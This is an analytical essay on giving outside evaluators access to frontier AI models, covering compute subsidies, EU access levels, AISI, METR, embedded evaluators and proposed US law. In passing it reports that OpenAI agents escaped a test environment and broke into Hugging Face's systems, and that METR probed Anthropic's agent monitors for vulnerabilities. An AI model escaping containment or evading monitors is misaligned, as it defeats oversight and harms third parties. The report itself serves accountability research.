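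Companies worry that deeper access would expose their trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors send their calculations to the company's servers, which would return the results without releasing the parameters. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, under the kind of confidentiality agreement that financial auditors sign. Researchers are still working out how to build an API that is flexible enough for serious white-box work but doesn't reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. If companies built one, they would also supply the compute, and academics might need few GPUs of their own.

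### Levels of access and the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. This may mean "best practice," "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but the Code doesn't specify what evaluators should receive under each. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three matching access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

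| Level and matching term in the Code | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; the option to turn off filters | System prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model); topics in the training data; a list of safety measures; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
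| AL2, "the state of the art" | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; the probability the model gives each possible next token; control over how it selects tokens | Methods of internal tests; settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Internal activity and gradients; retraining towards a goal that the evaluator defines; full access to filters | Detailed contents of the training data; full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

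Even the lowest level offers much more than a paying customer gets. An academic who tests the public version of a model can't turn off its filters, so refusals may hide what the model can do. The company may also limit the number of requests, leaving the academic with too few answers for a reliable estimate. And the test begins after the company has released the model, too late to influence that decision. A grant that pays for millions of API requests removes none of these obstacles unless the company also changes its terms.

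The companies had not always met the lowest level either. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time they could run existing tests but had little chance to design new ones or repeat any that failed. Companies have offered parts of AL2 before, including token probabilities and retraining on custom data. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for its benefits therefore comes from open models, and nobody knows how well it would work under a company's security rules.

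The match between the levels and the Code is the paper's interpretation, based on what companies have made public. A regulator might read the Code differently. The levels are also designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would be less useful to a researcher who wants to study political bias or check a company's energy-use figures.

### Whether researchers are short of compute

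A survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provides the best-known evidence that compute is not the main constraint on AI research. CSET published a report on it in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) presented the results at a leading AI conference. The researchers collected email addresses for about 27,000 people in the US who had published at top AI conferences and in top journals, then added about 3,900 people from industry found through LinkedIn. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, mostly in June and July 2022. About two thirds of the people who finished the survey worked in academia. If everyone on the list received an invitation, fewer than 2% replied.

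Ninety percent of the survey's respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant project of the previous five years, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Asked what they would spend the money on first if their project's budget doubled, 52% said hiring and only about a fifth said compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or people than because they lacked compute.

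Academics and industry researchers gave surprisingly similar answers to the survey. Academics had spent less money on their most compute-intensive projects, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours. The academics may have been using slower chips, but the survey did not measure chip speed. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, yet they were not significantly more worried about the future.

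Heavy users of compute were the exception. Respondents who had used more GPU-hours on their largest project worried more that a lack of compute would hold back their future work, and academics at the top of the range worried most. Gelles and colleagues warned that these researchers might also be the first to apply for public compute, so a subsidy could widen the gap between heavy and light users.

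Compute still mattered to many of the others. About three quarters of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they didn't have enough of it. When asked what the government could usefully provide, 268 people chose compute, compared with 325 for grant money and 238 for data. In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita, who co-authored the survey, explained the low level of concern by saying that academics without much compute had already moved into fields that didn't need it. Someone who has given up on large models won't report a shortage, but might return to them if compute became available.

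The survey is weak evidence about evaluation today. It took place a few months before ChatGPT's release, and the respondents worked in every branch of AI, including robotics and computer vision. They answered mostly about their own research projects, and nobody asked them what they would need to test a company's model. More importantly, access to other people's models was not one of the choices. The results suggest that compute was not the main shortage for most researchers in 2022, but they can't show that access was. A few respondents raised access in the open question, and one of them asked for an open version of GPT-3.

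Micah Musser, another of the survey's authors, argued in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, a 2023 opinion article in The Hill, that safety research doesn't necessarily take much compute and that companies were neglecting it. He thought a national resource should support such work instead of copying the large language models that industry was already building.

The split between light and heavy users is probably the most relevant result. In the chart of how worry rises with compute use, the lowest band is below 50 GPU-hours and the highest is above 50,000. An ordinary test of an open model, such as asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1,000 questions (an estimated eleven GPU-hours), falls in the lowest band, while repeating DeepSeek-V3's training run falls far into the highest. If the 2022 pattern still holds, compute is a serious problem for people who want to replicate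 training runs and a minor one for people who want to ask a model questions, though the shortage of talent would affect both groups.

### Having access without permission to use it

A company's agreement to provide a model doesn't guarantee that a researcher can use it. In *After the Award*, Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, looked at what happens between the offer of AI access and the start of the research. She found 15 programmes for academic and nonprofit researchers and recorded their public terms on 19 September 2026. Of the ten that met her criteria, OpenAI ran two and Anthropic four. The others were NAIRR's pilot and schemes run by the University of Toronto, Stanford and a group of Connecticut institutions. Some offered accounts, and others credits or computing time.

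Lavinda drew up ten questions about each programme, such as who could apply, how long the access lasted and who was responsible for its use. AI models helped to answer them in two passes, neither of which had access to the other's results. She expected many hidden requirements that a researcher could meet only with the university's help, but both passes found just three across all ten programmes.

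The terms were much vaguer about what came after an award. Six programmes did not say how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients had used it or what they achieved. In eight programmes on one pass and nine on the other, the terms did not make clear that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by the university. Lavinda calls the difference between receiving access and having permission to use it the "authorization gap." The University of Toronto's was the only programme that both passes judged free of this problem. NAIRR's terms were unclear on this point, so the problem can also affect publicly funded compute.

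The result about permission is less reliable than the others. The two passes gave the same classification for only five of the ten programmes. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.275. The count also includes programmes whose terms were only ambiguous, and a researcher at one of those might have no trouble in practice.

Lavinda also described her own case at a US university. She had received a workspace with 25 accounts for her team, but university policy required staff to contact the technology office before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether her students could use the workspace with public scientific data. She received an automatic ticket but no substantive answer within 18 days, and she still had none when she published the paper. A single self-reported case can't show how often this happens, and the study covers AI for all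 kinds of research rather than evaluation in particular. An evaluator could face a harder review, though, since many universities would hesitate to approve a project that deliberately elicits dangerous answers.

These delays complicate the argument that access should come first, because the company had done its part and the obstacle was inside the university. Lavinda recommends that universities name someone to make the decision and say how long it should take, and that programmes report how many awards lead to actual use. These measures would cost far less than a supercomputer.

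### Where access and compute depend on each other

Supporters of public compute reply that researchers need both, and that for open-weight models compute is often all they lack. The developer can't shut down a downloaded copy. Longpre and colleagues reported that much of the research on safety flaws used Meta's Llama 2 for this reason, even though many testers would rather study the closed systems that millions of people use. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) described cybersecurity researchers who were leaving restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese, that they could run themselves. They wanted tools for their own work and were not necessarily testing the models, but being able to run a model themselves would also help testers.

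A licence can still impose conditions. Under Llama 2's licence, anyone who used the model's outputs in certain intellectual property lawsuits lost the right to use the model. Hardware is the larger obstacle, since a typical academic's four GPUs can't hold a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public cluster could let academics test a claim about that model on the downloaded version instead of relying on the company's API.

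Tests on open models can't settle questions about closed ones. A university might find that a safety training method fails on DeepSeek's model, which wouldn't prove that Anthropic's safeguards fail but can give testers something to try on them. The attacks that carried over from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 2 needed compute for the search and only ordinary API access for the final check. But when an attack doesn't carry over, the tester can't tell whether the closed model is safer or just different from the open one.

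For closed models, better access can greatly reduce the compute a test requires. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only sample its answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer. If the company reveals the probability of each token, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact answer from a single pass through the text. Charnock and colleagues likewise say that token probabilities let evaluators who are short of time reach a statistically reliable result with fewer samples.

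Some forms of access increase the need for compute. Retraining a large model or running a long search using gradients takes far more computing power than asking the model questions. Someone has to pay for this work even if it runs on the company's servers. When the company pays, the tester depends on it for the machines as well as the model, and public money could reduce that dependence.

A public computing programme could also help academics get access to models. Longpre's proposal would have NAIRR help choose the institutions that approve testers, and Anderljung's would have it provide an API to commercial models. Both need the companies' cooperation, which buying more GPUs would not secure. A government that wants academics to check claims about closed models would therefore have to negotiate access before it could know how much compute to buy, though it can start with the compute for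 open-weight models.

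## The view that public compute increases dependence on the companies being tested

Some critics object to public compute even when researchers have access to the models. They expect governments to rent the machines from large technology companies, several of which also develop the models that academics would be checking. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, for example, all sell cloud computing and develop AI models. A programme meant to make researchers independent could end up paying these companies and making researchers dependent on them.

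The dispute began while the US government was planning NAIRR. In 2020, Stanford HAI and other universities had called for a National Research Cloud, which would give academics computing power and government data. Congress created a task force in January 2021 to plan one, and the task force asked for public comments.

### The 2021 submission

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research groups that study the social effects of AI, urged the task force to reconsider the project. They argued that for years to come only the large technology companies could supply computing on the scale proposed, so the government would have to license it from them. The programme was meant to "democratize" AI research, but in their view it would strengthen the companies that already dominated the field and make them harder to regulate.

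The groups also thought the plan would steer research towards the companies' methods. Cloud companies supply both the machines and the software that researchers use to build and test models. The groups argued that company money had already drawn computer science over the previous decade towards projects that needed huge amounts of data and compute, because people regarded that work as the cutting edge. They said subsidised compute would push the field further in that direction and do little for the lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community organisations who had exposed many of AI's harms without needing much computing power.

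They proposed spending the money on scholarships, on fellowships that placed social researchers in federal agencies, and on public forums where people harmed by AI could influence its design. They also wanted the National Science Foundation to expand its AI research institutes and stop companies from co-funding them.

These critics did not object to checking companies' claims. In FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who signed the submission, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech." She supported audits of corporate AI systems but called them "just the floor" of what was needed. Her side and supporters of public compute disagreed mainly about whether buying computing time would produce such audits.

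### How dependence could affect findings

Whittaker (2021) argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that AI's recent advances came mostly from data and compute held by a few companies, not from scientific breakthroughs. Academics who want to study modern AI therefore need the companies' resources, which gives the companies influence over what universities investigate and what the public learns about AI. She compared this influence to that of the US military during the Cold War, when the military shaped academic research and dissenters were punished.

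A researcher who hopes to renew a grant of computing time has a reason to avoid a project that might embarrass the provider, even if the company censors nothing and nobody there mentions the project. The effect is hard to measure because a study that nobody starts leaves no record. The Cold War comparison shows that a funder can shape a field, but not how strongly AI companies do so today.

Whittaker's example also complicates the case for public money, because the funder was a government. A government that wants its AI industry to beat foreign rivals may not welcome research that makes the industry look bad. Researchers using publicly owned machines would be protected from the companies but would still need protection from the agency that allocates computing time.

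### AI Now's later criticism of NAIRR

The NAIRR pilot opened in 2024, and the task force wanted a larger programme to follow it. In *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, Kak and West (2024) renewed AI Now's criticism of that larger programme. By their account, the plan set aside $2.25 billion for contracts that would mostly subsidise commercial cloud providers. They accepted that this was a practical way to start, since there were few alternatives, but expected it to entrench the largest firms.

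The pilot offered a more mixed set of resources than the 2021 submission had predicted. Researchers could apply for time on existing government supercomputers, as well as for credits and model access donated by companies. Kak and West objected that some donors could reserve their gifts for particular kinds of institution or research. Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote both the submission and the later critique, said in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) that the free model access often came "with some strings attached."

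Those conditions matter more for evaluation than the subsidy does. A company could donate credits for medical research on its model but none for testing the model's safeguards. Kak and West described the restrictions only in general terms, so it isn't clear how often those restrictions kept evaluators out.

Kak and West also doubted that a $2.6 billion programme could compete with the industry, when Amazon had pledged $35 billion for data centres in Virginia alone. This is a good argument against using public compute to build rival models, but a weaker one against using it for tests, most of which need far less compute than the developer used to build the model.

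Their own survey of state programmes included an alternative to renting. New York planned to build a computing centre for a group of universities under a project called Empire AI, with $275 million from the state and $125 million from private donors. According to the 2021 submission, there was no plausible way to build large-scale computing without the big technology companies' platforms and tools. Empire AI was much smaller than the national plan, but it suggests the prediction was too strong.

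Even a publicly owned centre has to buy chips. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a study of countries' efforts to control their own AI infrastructure, found that Nvidia supplied the graphics processors for 45% of the projects it tracked, so public money still goes to a dominant company. Owning the machines addresses the worry about control much better than the worry about subsidy, because a chipmaker has much less control over a machine it has sold than a cloud company has over an account it can close.

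### The reply from Stanford

Four of the people behind Stanford's plan answered the critics in *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, an opinion article in The Hill. They told those worried about concentrated power in AI research, "We're already there." They argued that the companies would pull further ahead without a research cloud, and that wider access would let more people outside industry examine and audit AI systems.

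The full plan, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), appeared in October 2021, the same month as the critics' submission. It recommended that the government first pay for credits on commercial clouds, because a new supercomputer would take about two years to build, on top of the time needed to choose a contractor. The government would also pilot publicly owned machines to find out whether they could be as easy to use as the commercial clouds, and would use the results to decide which to rely on later.

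Stanford HAI's blueprint recommended trying something similar to building a supercomputer centre, which was closer to the critics' position than they had reason to expect. Their submission quoted the institute's co-director, John Etchemendy, who had earlier told *Science* that building such a centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would soon be obsolete.

Ho and colleagues conceded that a research cloud would not break up the industry's power. They also pointed out that a public cluster would need hardware from other concentrated industries, and probably a large company to build it. The weak point of their plan is that researchers would start on a company's cloud and move to public machines later. Once thousands of them have set up their work there, moving it takes time and money, and a later government could easily drop the public machines.

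The blueprint's disclosures show how common these ties are. Stanford had lobbied for the law that created the task force, and HAI received money and cloud computing from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. HAI's policy bars donors from choosing research topics or controlling publication. Ho and colleagues concluded that the cloud companies' services were much more expensive than public machines. Whittaker's argument would have led one to expect a more flattering report, though one report can't show that donations are harmless.

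### Renting compared with owning

Ho and colleagues based their comparison on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. They estimated from budget documents that building Summit and maintaining it for five years cost about $192 million, including interest. They then priced the same number of V100s on Amazon's cloud under its cheapest long-term plan. They extended the plan from three years to five and applied the 10% discount that one large university had negotiated.

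Under constant use, renting cost 7.5 times as much as owning, and Amazon would have had to cut its list price by 88% to match Summit. When researchers used the machines at full capacity for only 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, renting still cost 2.8 times as much, even though an owned machine would have stood idle three quarters of the time.

The blueprint also collected earlier comparisons, and in all of them renting cost more.

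| Comparison | Cost of renting as a multiple of owning |
|---|---|
| Summit, constant use | 7.5 |
| Summit, fluctuating use | 2.8 |
| Purdue University | 2.7 (Amazon), 3.2 (Microsoft), 5.5 (Google) |
| Indiana University | about 2.5 |
| Virginia Tech | about 8.8 |
| Compute Canada, 2016 | 4 to 10 |

The Summit ratio depends heavily on which costs of owning are counted. The $192 million covers little beyond the hardware and its upkeep, while a cloud price also includes electricity, buildings and staff. The Oak Ridge computing facility requested $225 million in 2021 alone to operate all its systems. If that whole amount were added to Summit's costs every year, owning it for five years would cost about $1.3 billion, against roughly $1.4 billion for renting under constant use. Under fluctuating use, renting would be far cheaper. This calculation deliberately overstates Summit's running costs,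 since Summit was only one of the facility's systems, but it shows that such costs could remove most of the financial advantage of owning.

Other omissions made the cloud look cheaper. The comparison left out most storage costs, and Compute Canada, which ran shared machines for Canadian researchers, had found commercial storage 40 times as expensive as its own. It also left out government security rules, which would probably have raised the cloud companies' prices.

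The ratio of 7.5 is not a reliable guide to prices in 2026. It is based on a chip already in use in 2018 and one company's rates from 2021, and Ho and colleagues warned that prices would change. There doesn't seem to be a published update. Calculating a new ratio would require current rental and purchase prices for the same chip, along with the full cost of running it.

The factors behind the ratio have changed less. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) notes that cloud companies still sell computing on demand, by reservation or under a longer commitment, and that customers compete hard for GPUs. The University of Florida (2026) advises universities that owning a large system means paying for power, cooling and specialist staff, and that the cloud suits uneven workloads.

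Evaluators' need for compute is often uneven. A group may need many GPUs in the week a model comes out and few for months afterwards, so a group working alone might do better to rent GPUs than buy them. A shared public cluster can run other people's work when evaluators don't need it, but it would be less useful if every group of evaluators needed it in the same week.

### Who controls the infrastructure in real evaluations

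*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 paper by Sumaya Nur Adan and six co-authors, examined how much control evaluators had over their own work. Its framework, PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), divides power into design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over compute, data, funding and access to the model.

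Access means the terms on which evaluators get resources, including for how long. Adequacy means how rigorous the test is and how well it suits the settings where people use the model. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, repeat the work and publish the results without a provider's approval.

Three of the researchers separately coded 12 African evaluation projects and settled their disagreements by discussion. In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design. In five, African researchers led the design but controlled no infrastructure, though two of these were reviews that ran no models. In the other three, African researchers led the design and had at least partial control of the infrastructure.

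Only two projects were rated highly independent. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of machine time paid for by a foundation. A team at South African universities studied how well models detect sentiment in tweets, using its own computers and cloud services it rented from Google and Amazon at its own expense. Neither project needed a supercomputer. The South African team's rating suggests that renting from a large company does not by itself make researchers dependent, but neither team was testing a closed commercial model.

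Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never scored above partial independence. Adan and her co-authors acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they counted the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Four teams that relied on company credits still published independently. The ratings therefore describe what a provider could do to these projects and are not evidence that any provider interfered.

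The researchers also checked whether the pattern was just due to scarce resources in Africa. They coded the roles of ten government AI institutes in three international testing exercises, producing 29 records. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud and related threats, but Singapore ran them. Canada is much richer, yet the reports don't record it running a model in any of the exercises either. The documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

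Adan and her co-authors then compared the published terms, as of December 2025, of the programmes that had supported the African projects. No provider offered long-term access that renewed automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic required researchers to apply again, and OpenAI did not disclose how long an award lasted. None of the commercial programmes had public rules on what recipients could publish, so researchers could not tell in advance whether a critical paper would cause trouble.

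Foundation grants also run out, although the one that paid for Sunbird's work came from a programme that can fund several years at a time. Unlike an AI company, a foundation deciding whether to renew a grant usually has no product under test.

### An example: testing a model with its owner's credits

Suppose a university group wants to know how often a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in English and Kiswahili. It has 2,000 questions and wants ten answers per question in each language, or 40,000 in total. The company donates enough credits for 50,000 answers, which leaves 10,000 for following up on surprising results.

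The company could influence this study at several points, and the table shows which would remain if the group had free use of a publicly owned computer.

| What the company could do | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which groups and topics get credits | Remains | Removed |
| Limit the number of answers | Remains | Removed |
| See the questions and identify the testers | Remains | Removed |
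| Change or withdraw the model during the study | Remains | Removed |
| Supply the AI model that scores the answers | Removed | Removed |
| Refuse further credits after a bad result | Remains | Removed |
| Employ or fund members of the group | Remains | Remains |

The company could weaken the study without forbidding any of it, by giving the group only half the credits. The group could then collect only 25,000 answers. It would have to drop a language or ask each question only about six times, and it might miss advice that the chatbot gives occasionally.

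Public compute would do little to reduce this dependence if the model is closed, because the evaluators could not run the model on it. They could use it to store and analyse the results, and to score the answers with a different, open-weight model instead of the company's own. But they would still have to send every question to the company's servers, where the company could recognise their account and keep the questions.

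Public money for buying API access would help more, because the company would no longer choose which projects to support, set the number of free queries or decide whether to renew the credits. It could still close the account under its terms of service or replace the model halfway through a study.

If the model is open-weight and fits on the public computer, the group can download it and generate all 40,000 answers there without showing the questions to the company that made it. If the government rents the computer from that company, the group again depends partly on the company, although a government contract is harder to cancel than a gift of credits. Renting from a company with no stake in the model avoids most of this problem.

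Personal and financial ties remain in either case. Uhura, one of the African projects that Adan and her co-authors coded, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in six African languages. OpenAI donated credits, and several of the paper's authors worked there. Public funding for the credits would not have changed who employed the authors. A funder could require researchers to disclose such ties, or bar them for some studies, as AI Now and Data & Society wanted the National Science Foundation to do with company funding for its institutes.

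## The view that specialist evaluators should come before universities

Government institutes, nonprofit evaluators and professional auditors could also check a company's claims, and some people would give them money and model access before academics. Their argument is mostly about timing and trust. A company may give evaluators a few weeks with an unreleased model, which suits a team that already has its tests, software and engineers in place, but not a doctoral student who first has to apply for a grant. Companies also have to decide whom to trust with secrets, and they will find it easier to sign contracts with a few organisations than with hundreds of university groups.

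More GPUs would not solve either problem for a university. But specialists accept limits on what they publish in exchange for deeper access, and most get that access only because a company allows it.

### AISI and METR

The UK government set up AISI in 2023, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards against misuse, the skills a model would need to escape human control, and effects on society such as political persuasion.

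In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check that its scoring matched what works in practice. A university biology department could run a study like this, but few universities could also build simulated company networks for models to attack and keep both sets of tests ready for each new model.

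AISI often gets early access to models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. A year later, it examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an American nonprofit, focuses on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR (2025) announced that it would regularly assess whole companies as well as individual models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. At Anthropic, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An academic outside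 the company could not do this with public compute alone.

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. It saw an unredacted draft for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026 it publicly disagreed with the company, finding that one section of a risk report did not support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It then published an updated review to account for changes Anthropic planned.

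METR returned to the subject of AI that automates AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review also shows that specialists can be slow, since it covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out almost four months later, on 5 November.

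The table compares the two organisations with a typical university group.

| | AISI | METR | Typical university group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Some models before release or without safeguards, by voluntary agreement | Internal models, raw reasoning and confidential documents, by agreement | Public APIs and open-weight models |
| Staff | Permanent researchers and engineers in several subjects | Permanent specialists, six of them inside Anthropic | Academics and doctoral students, mostly alone or in small teams |
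| Compute | Its own testing platform, and company machines for closed models | Partly company equipment | About four GPUs for days at a time |
| Speed | Can report around a model's release | Sometimes before release, sometimes months later | Starts after release |
| Independence | Free of the companies' money, but part of a government | Nonprofit that needs companies' consent for deep access | Needs no consent for open-weight models, but may use company credits |
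| Freedom to publish | Withholds details of dangerous tests | States its own conclusions, but companies can redact evidence | Mostly free, within the terms of service |

It isn't clear how much AISI relies on Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol that is part of the AIRR. No title or summary on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 mentions it. AISI would need a large cluster mainly for open-weight models, which it does test. In July, for example, it reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cyber skills matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

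### Evaluators that companies choose and pay

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators could observe a model during training, question employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Their combined investment of at least $2 billion would be most of the $2.6 billion once planned for all of NAIRR.

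Accenture has its own interests in how well Anthropic does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Accenture also earns money by helping other organisations adopt AI, so a damaging finding could hurt its business. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly, though it said that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code seems to conflict with the condition on operational dependence.

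Accounting firms regularly do honest audits of the clients who pay them, but they follow common standards and answer to regulators and courts. Anthropic acknowledged that embedded evaluators had no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

Companies and evaluators have also argued over who decides what the public can read. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence." Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Under one proposal, employees would watch the evaluators work. Another would bar people embedded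 at one company from working at a second at the same time, which would make the two harder to compare.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts. Reuters had also seen a contract that apparently let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, so some companies may have allowed evaluators much more freedom than this.

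Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR staff had started work with employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that the company could not veto the evaluators' conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasised that it could still require redactions.

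Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed that both were right. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and AP (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

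Redactions had mattered less in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato said that it had cut material including some long extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist," and that none of the cuts affected the conclusions.

Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. That is better than trusting Anthropic's judgement of itself, because METR has no model to sell. But in 2020 Brundage and colleagues wanted companies to make claims that outsiders could test for themselves, and the assessment falls short of that because a second group could not repeat it without the same access.

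### How far evaluators depend on goodwill

METR worked under tighter limits when it investigated a security incident at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions, agreed with OpenAI in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR called the investigation "brief." California's law on frontier models did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because it defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk.

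Evaluators also need AI companies' employees to be willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026), the researchers warn that other employees may now hesitate to raise concerns or work with independent experts.

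These accounts don't settle who is right. A company has good reason to control who gives out confidential information, even to an evaluator it has invited in. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who aren't sure what the rules allow, and have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, will probably tell evaluators less. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing which employees may talk to evaluators and about what.

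### What the law could change

In the EU, evaluators no longer depend entirely on companies' consent. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

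The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and they could come from universities. Whoever does the testing will need experience in designing tests as well as running them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined joint testing exercises in which the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, ran tests that others had designed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925) has a more detailed plan for outside evaluators. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with sponsors from both parties. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets two levels of outside review, based on a developer's finances over the previous three years.

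| Developer's revenue and AI spending | Outside review |
|---|---|
| More than $50 million and at least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
| More than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

Only an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department could do the continuing assessment. To get a licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the report before officials read it. It would also have to describe any important limits on its access. According to the Office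 of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

These rules would give evaluators a legal right to much of what METR now has to negotiate. But the developer would still choose its verifier, so the verifier would have a reason to keep the developer happy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent enough. The bill would also stop states from setting new requirements for auditing frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

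The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors built on, had a part on whistleblower protection. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such part, so the bill might do little for an employee in the position the three OpenAI researchers describe. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the bill had not moved beyond committee by September, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

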